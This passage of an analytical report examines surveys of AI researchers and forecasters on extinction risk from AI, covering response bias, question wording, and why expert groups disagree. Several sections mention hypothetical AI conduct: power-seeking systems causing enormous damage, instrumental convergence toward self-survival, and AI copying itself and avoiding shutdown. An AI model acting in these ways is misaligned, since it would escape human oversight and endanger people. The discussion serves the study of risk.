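O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a much broader group in the summer of 2024. They collected 43,325 AI papers from a website where researchers post work before peer review, identified 165,226 authors, and invited 99,516 of them at random. These authors include scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three.

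The category "existential risk" contained 3.4% of the answers, or roughly 125 people. The answers were split among so many categories that even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Four other categories overlap with what Grace and colleagues asked about: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One respondent in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which sounds like the outcome that Grace and colleagues group with extinction. All five categories add up to 12%, but that is a maximum, since one answer can count in several categories and some of these worries have nothing to do with extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's summary for a British research program, acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell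 the full story", because a larger group worries about controlling future AI.

Even so, researchers clearly think of malicious use, misuse and misinformation more often than extinction. This is compatible with a median of 5%, as the 2023 survey shows. Grace and colleagues had 1,345 of their respondents rate eleven scenarios by how much concern each deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. Yet the same group of researchers typically gave extinction-level outcomes a 5% or 10% chance.

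Both teams' results are easy to overstate. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. AGI is a contested term that usually means AI that matches humans in all areas, and the survey did not define it, so it is hard to know what respondents were agreeing to. Even so, it would be odd for people who see AI as normal technology to consider AGI inevitable. Respondents who did consider it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%).

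People who cite the 2023 survey often shorten its result to "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction", which leaves out disempowerment. Katja Grace acknowledges that this can mislead in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she answers critics on behalf of the research group that ran the survey. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about those. Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction, which could matter a great deal to a life insurer or a charity concerned with future generations.

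### Who answered and who did not

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4%. Both are right, since the first figure includes everyone who started the survey, while the second includes only the completed surveys that the team analysed, after leaving out people who had not ticked "yes" on a consent form.

| | 2023 survey (18,459 working addresses) | 2024 survey (99,516 invitations) |
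|---|---|---|
| Opened or started it | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Entered the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

When AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with the other team's 4%, it counts people who answered a single question in one survey but only those who completed the other. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 14.4% and 5.3%, so AI Impacts still has a clear advantage, but a smaller one. By either count, at least five out of six invited researchers are missing from each survey.

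These absences matter if they produce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. A simple identity shows how large the error could be:

p = r × p(respondents) + (1 − r) × p(non-respondents)

In the 2023 survey, 15% of the invited researchers responded, and 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from about 6% (0.15 × 0.38), if no non-respondents share it, to about 91%, if they all do. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size is under two percentage points, but it covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample, not the much larger uncertainty about non-respondents' views.

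Neither extreme is believable. A more useful calculation starts from how much more readily worried researchers answer than unworried ones:

true odds = observed odds ÷ relative willingness to answer

If worried researchers, meaning those who give at least 10%, are three times as likely to answer as the rest, the survey overstates their share. The odds among respondents are 38 to 62, or 0.61. Dividing by three gives odds of 0.20 among all researchers invited, so about 17% of them would be worried. A third of the worried researchers would then have answered, and about 11% of the others. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer, their true share would be about 23%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 55%.

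Because the response rate does not appear in this second formula, a threefold difference in willingness to respond distorts a survey that 4% of people answer as much as one that 40% answer. A low response rate leaves more room for bias but does not create it, so a board should spend less time comparing response rates and more time considering whether people's opinions could have affected their decision to answer.

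### The critics and the replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how Grace and colleagues framed their questions, arguing that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat. It also cites critics who think a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from the harm AI already does to privacy and labor rights. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. A reader might reasonably suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part in such a survey.

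Grace's main reply is that most invitees did not know the survey would ask about risk. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen no more than three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If many researchers had found the extinction questions offensive, more would have quit when they reached those questions. The $50 payment also gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

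The low drop-out rate reduces the risk of bias only in the 2023 results. In the 2022 survey, 27% of the 738 respondents did not finish, and 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes. Of these, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower chance, the share would have been 36%, and the apparent fall from 48% to 38% between the two years would vanish. A board should therefore be wary of anyone who cites that fall as proof that researchers became less worried.

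Grace also examined the respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for an extinction-level outcome was 5% too, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. Only about 10% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. These results are strong evidence against the suspicion that campaigners filled the survey, but weaker evidence against the possibility that sceptics stayed away. A researcher who finds the whole idea absurd may never have given it much thought, and if such people recognized the organizers' names and deleted the email, the respondents who had hardly thought about the matter would also be unrepresentative.

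In a further survey in 2024, Grace gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts suggests that such objections could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the figure is that high. If all of those objectors would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the share of researchers putting it at 10% or more would fall from 38% to 35%.

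Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. These gaps probably had little effect on the headline result, since industry and academia had the same median and women made up only about a tenth of either group. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to answer, and respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a higher median probability for extinction-level outcomes (10%) than those with one from Europe or North America (5%). Their underrepresentation would make the published figure slightly too low.

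None of the measured differences in willingness to answer reaches a factor of two. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the share who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would be 17%. That difference is larger than any measured, so 17% is probably a low estimate. Pushing the share down to 10% would take a difference of more than fivefold. The 5% median is much more sensitive to such differences. Because 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, most researchers would put the probability below 5% if those respondents were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else. AI Impacts argues persuasively that massive bias is implausible, but a smaller bias could still lower the median.

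A board is therefore safer relying on the size of the worried minority than on the median. About 1,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in a single year, answering in private and with no cause to promote, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, while about 1,700 gave them a lower chance. Grace makes a similarly modest claim, that the survey refutes the once-common assumption that nobody working in AI is worried about existential risk.

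The 2024 survey is more exposed to these problems. O'Donovan and colleagues paid no respondents, and they acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. Because the response rate was 4.3%, the share of researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. The true share is presumably small, because even if people with that worry were only a third as likely to answer as others, it would be about 10%. A gap that large would be surprising, since people worried about existential risk are usually eager to discuss it.

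The organizers' sympathies also deserve some attention. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, paid for Grace's survey. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, and that spending about $100,000 to reduce bias would make little sense if the aim were to please a funder with biased results. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the focus of AI safety on "long-term, speculative risks". There is no sign that either team manipulated its data, but a team's view of how much attention extinction deserves can affect what it asks. Grace's survey asked about extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question in which few people would bring it up.

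### How wording changes the answer

A framing effect occurs when people answer a question differently because of a change in its wording or format, even though that change should not matter. Grace and colleagues tested for framing effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of their questions, and some of the effects they found were very large.

One group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than sixty years, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

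The two versions also differed slightly in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may make full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

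The format of the question about tasks also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The middle estimate was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. An insurer that quotes any one of these dates as the expert view is quoting a figure that depends partly on how the question was asked.

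Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, found a far larger effect on estimates of existential risk from AI, though their subjects were college graduates, not AI researchers. Some subjects saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% risk, which most foundations would treat as an emergency, into a risk of roughly 1 in 20 million, which they would ignore.

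AI Impacts has several replies. Someone who really believes the chance is one in a million, and thinks they must enter a whole percentage, would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant tiny numbers. People who have thought more about advanced AI also give somewhat higher probabilities, even though they have presumably seen more examples of rare events. Finally, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and even if the effect is real, the lower answers may be less reliable.

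These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers meant something minuscule. But the point about typing 0 or 1 assumes that respondents had a number in mind before they read the question. Many people, asked for the probability of something they have hardly considered, will make one up on the spot. They then tend to give ordinary percentages if the question has a box for percentages, and very small fractions if it includes an example about lightning. In that case neither answer reflects a settled opinion. Grace and colleagues suggest that training in mathematics may make AI researchers less prone to this, which is plausible but would need to be tested by running the experiment on them.

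Survey questions that don't ask for a probability offer a partial check on those that do. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 people out of a target population of 6,323 took part, and "plausible" can mean anything from conceivable to likely. Still, about a third of respondents did not treat the risk as negligible, and their answers were not shaped by being asked for a percentage.

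Comparing several verbal questions can also expose a loaded one. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 77% prioritized building AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Few people would probably oppose such a balance, so the result is weak evidence of how respondents would trade safety against progress. A more informative result from the same survey is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold that opinion about current approaches and still expect a different method to succeed soon.

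A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues had a response rate of about 8%, though O'Donovan and colleagues consider it more robust than most. Bao and colleagues classed 41% of the scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, and 21% as simply positive. This fits the 2023 survey, in which 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The agreement has some value as evidence because the two teams asked quite different questions.

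### Old answers and a new survey

The two largest surveys are older than their publication dates suggest. One appeared as a journal article in October 2025 and the other as a paper in March 2026, but the researchers gave their answers in October 2023 and the summer of 2024, respectively. Opinion in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Grace's 2024 survey would help update these figures, but its results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts published its replies to critics.

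*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a news report from November, covers a more recent survey of AI researchers. More than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

Researchers may well have become much more cautious, but the two figures can't establish it. The 2023 question concerned the speed of AI progress in general rather than frontier systems, and optimism rather than support for a policy. Its options also did not include stopping. In addition, "slowing or stopping" combines people who want a modest delay with people who want to end the work, and a regulator would need to know how many are in each group.

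Before relying on the new figure, an organization should find the original survey and check who was invited, what they were told in the invitation and how many answered. Uneven response rates can easily reverse a slim majority. If 55% of respondents favored slowing or stopping, and supporters were one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else, the share among the people invited would be about 45%.

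## Why different groups of experts give different probabilities

The 2023 survey's results would represent only people who publish at AI conferences, even if every invited researcher had answered. Other groups also have a claim to expertise on AI risk, and some give probabilities many times higher or lower. The reason for these differences affects which group an organization should listen to.

### The groups side by side

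From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in AI or another threat to humanity. The others were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations.

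The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and the general public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round, which took place in May and June 2026.

The highest figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Attendees answered a survey beforehand, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

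| Group | Date | Outcome in the question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 Summit attendees | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 1,321 authors at AI conferences | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% |
| 29 AI specialists in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
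| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| 30 AI specialists in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| Experts on the standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

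The highest and lowest medians, 25% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of 66, but the questions differ too. The Summit question did not mention AI, and one attendee was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. The question also counted permanent disempowerment, and another attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The tournament would not have counted a future in which AI systems held all the power but billions of people survived. The dates also matter, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

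The tournament's results show how much the definition matters. When the question changed from catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) to near-total extinction, the specialists' median fell from 12% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 2.13% to 0.38%. A trustee who compared the specialists' answer about catastrophe with the superforecasters' answer about extinction would greatly exaggerate their disagreement. But even when both groups answered the same question in the same months, the specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe.

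Each of the standing panel's two figures is conditional on a scenario for AI progress. The 2% figure applies to the slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and the 10% figure applies to the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. To get a single probability, an organization has to decide how likely each scenario is. If it considered only these two and gave the rapid one a 25% chance, the result would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

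An organization can't take that weight directly from the 23% given for rapid progress in the panel's first report, because the experts were predicting what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that 23% of a divided panel will say so gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The report originally seemed to present the figure as the chance of rapid progress, but according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

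### People who choose to study the risk

Many safety researchers probably chose the subject because they were already worried. This self-selection can produce a large gap between groups' estimates even if nobody learns anything from the work.

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 put the risk at 25% or more. If 100 of those 1,000 go into safety research, along with 45 of the other 9,000, then 100 of the 145 safety researchers put the risk at 25% or more. The median estimate among safety researchers is therefore at least 25%, while the median for the whole field could be 2%.

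Summit attendees had chosen to work on threats to humanity's survival, and the organizers had then chosen to invite them. The organizers caution that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention. Even so, the attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

Interest in the subject alone may lead people to give high probabilities. In the Harvard audience described earlier, people who had read little about the risk arrived with estimates about as high as those who had read a great deal, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

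Selection can also lower a group's estimate. People who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which would leave less worried people at AI companies and conferences. Superforecasters earned that title mostly on questions that close within a year or two. People who expect little change usually do well on such questions, so this selection may favor those who are slow to expect upheaval.

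The safety researchers may still be right, since some of them may have chosen the field because they understood the danger before others did. But in the example above, a board that already knows that a tenth of all researchers are very worried learns nothing new from the safety field's high median, and would be mistaken to treat it as independent evidence.

### Whether knowledge makes people worry

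A rival explanation is that safety researchers worry more because they know more. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* argues for something like this. It surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, about their knowledge of safety research and their opinions on the risk. Sixty-three percent of them had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

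Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

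The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and worry about AI is weak (0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Learning about the concept may make people more worried, but people who already fear AI may also be more likely to read about it and pick up the term. A survey taken on a single day can't distinguish between these explanations, because people who know the term would worry more in either case.

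A few safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation. Field recruited most of them through the fellowship program that funded the survey. Their published average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for the academics and 3.57 for the industry researchers.

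These averages imply that being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.4 with agreeing that the risks are overstated. Suppose it also correlates at 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is plausible for people who work on the subject. Knowledge and agreement would then correlate at −0.4 × 0.5, or −0.2, even if knowledge made no difference to agreement within any of the three groups (academics, industry researchers and safety researchers).

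The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning methods. A sceptic could therefore also argue that safety researchers might be worried because they know too little about engineering, just as engineers might be calm because they know too little about safety research.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask doctoral students for their estimates before they choose a specialty and again some years later. If self-selection explains the gap, future safety researchers will already be more worried than their classmates at the start. If knowledge explains it, they will start out with similar estimates and grow more worried as they learn. A faster method would be to teach the material to randomly chosen AI researchers and see whether their estimates rise above those of colleagues who were not taught it.

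Field tried a very small version of the second method. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about danger from advanced technology, and the fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued after it.

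The Harvard event had a larger effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the risk, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. But there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study. The result is decent evidence that a good speaker can persuade willing listeners who are new to the arguments, but poor evidence that AI researchers are calm because they don't know the arguments.

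### Eight weeks of argument

A better test of the knowledge explanation would give sceptics far more than five minutes of reading. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project ran through April and May 2023 with 22 participants.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the team expected to give more than 10%. The team found them partly through staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

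Both groups estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

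After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who was only correcting a typo.

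By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the form the other gave them, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Participants in such adversarial collaborations are often slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

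Most AI researchers have presumably spent far less than 80 hours on the case for extinction risk, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that these sceptics would worry if they only knew the arguments. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one participant objected that the organizers had picked the sceptics for their scepticism. Anyone the arguments had persuaded during the tournament would not have qualified. This is a serious limitation, because it means the project can't be used to predict how an average AI researcher would respond to the same 80 hours. However, the tournament's superforecasters were not chosen for their views on AI, and months of exchanges with specialists had not persuaded them either.

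### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to the participants' prior assumptions. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone would be hard. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived on new continents, and they considered the arrival of something more intelligent than humans dangerous by default. Some of them thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

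Both groups used a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, but they disagreed about which cases are similar. No one has built a machine more capable than humans in every way, so there is no historical precedent for deciding which comparison is better. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

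Long arguments can turn modest differences into enormous ones. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of four steps, each assuming the ones before it:

- People will be able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
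- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion (65%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the four steps gives about 14% by 2070. His estimate for an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps, was 5%. Someone who considers each of the four steps half as likely gets less than 1% instead of 14%. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of 16 overall while differing only by a factor of two on each step.

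Different expectations about the speed of AI progress also contribute to the disagreement, but they don't explain all of it. The standing panel's experts judged a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the specialists' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2%. The shared assumption narrowed the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

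The participants in the adversarial collaboration largely agreed that powerful AI is coming but disagreed about what would happen next. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

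The groups gave much closer probabilities when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
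| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Both groups gave serious trouble a substantial probability, but the concerned group expected it within a lifetime. A charity that cares about distant generations might see little practical difference between 30% and 40% over a thousand years, while an insurer whose policies end in a decade will care mainly about the first row.

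Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates. The most promising was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

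The sceptics could not expect to change their estimates much, because a consistent person's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. For example, someone who now gives 0.1% cannot think there is more than a 10% chance of later giving 1%. A sceptic may therefore seem closed to evidence simply because their estimates are consistent.

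Some events would not help resolve the disagreement because people interpret them differently. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would think an existential catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of how dangerous AI had become.

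The evidence suggests that different starting assumptions explain most of the gap between superforecasters and concerned specialists. Self-selection probably explains why the concerned specialists' assumptions are so common among safety researchers. Learning the arguments about AI risk may well change the estimates of AI researchers who have never encountered them, but the studies so far are too small or too brief to show by how much.

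### Where the groups agree

Superforecasters give lower probabilities of extinction from AI than experts do, but they don't give lower probabilities for every AI risk. In the standing panel's ninth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's median was 35%.

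Both groups also thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a probability of about 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

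People's professions also seem to matter little for questions about the nearer future. In the panel's first rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between experts and superforecasters, and no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry or policy. If technical knowledge of AI were the main source of disagreement, economists and computer scientists would probably differ more.

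Some people who think extinction very unlikely still want more done about it. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Hadshar reports that when the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts against various threats to humanity, both the specialists and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share of each.

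### Choosing whom to count as an expert

Whom an organization counts as an expert can determine the probability of extinction it hears. Leaders of work on existential risk give about 25%, researchers who publish at the main AI conferences give 5%, and superforecasters give well under 1%. Each choice has a respectable argument for it, so a staff member who already knows the figures can pick the one they prefer and find an argument to justify it.

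Small changes in which experts are counted can matter as much. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Hadshar reports that the fifth of AI specialists who did this best gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the specialists as a whole. That top fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues' opinions carries over to predicting the distant future.

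Experts disagree about who counts as an expert. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would conclude if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group said they would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". After the tournament, a participant had complained that none of its specialists seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning, although the institute says they included well-published AI researchers. Other organizers define expertise even more broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an expert panel that included academics from Oxford and Harvard and two employees of an Australian bank.

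An organization can reduce selection bias by writing down its criteria for choosing experts before it looks at anyone's estimates. It should be especially wary of criteria that depend on what a person already believes. "Works full time on preventing AI catastrophe" is one, because few people would do that job if they thought the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million. "Has no involvement with AI safety" is another, because it excludes many of the people who found the arguments for AI risk persuasive. Criteria such as machine learning publications or a measured forecasting record are less circular, though they still favor some kinds of people over others.

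The organization should also choose its experts to suit the question. An insurer that wants the probability of a $100 billion AI disaster by 2035 would get similar answers from the panel's experts and its superforecasters, so it needn't spend long choosing between them. Their answers on extinction differ, so the choice matters more for a foundation asking about that. If the foundation's board reports one group's figure, it should name the group and include the figure from at least one group that disagrees.

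## How an outsider can judge which experts are more reliable

An organization that can't follow the arguments about AI risk can still look for evidence about the people who make them. Goldman lists five sources of it that a novice might use:

- the experts' arguments, and how they answer each other
- the agreement of further experts
- credentials and appraisals by other experts
- the experts' interests and biases
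- their track records

When more experts agree with a view, their agreement supports it only if they reached it at least partly on their own, which is hard to establish. A board can check other evidence of the experts' reliability more directly. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get.

### Arguments and answers

A novice can't check the technical premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from watching two experts argue. If one expert has a rebuttal to every point and the other never offers any, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and warns that people easily confuse it with polish. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, adds that judging by performance is unfair to people who speak with an accent or in a second language, and favors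 organizations with a large communications budget.

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) offers a simpler test, intended for anyone with a high-school education and web access. The test is whether a person keeps repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without addressing the refutation. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. A reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist. But if the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have passed the test despite being false, so the test detects only crude failures.

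Careless advocates on both sides of the AI debate would fail a test of whether they can state the other side's best arguments, but the best-informed people on each side would pass. By the end of the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, sceptics and concerned participants could each set out the other group's best arguments. A board can still get some use from the test by asking two experts who disagree to write a page each, exchange pages and reply. Doing this in writing removes most of the advantage of being a quick talker. A sceptic who thinks people can always switch off a dangerous system should be able to answer the prediction that capable systems will try to prevent this. A safety researcher who relies on that prediction should be able to say what evidence would count against it.

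### Credentials and conduct

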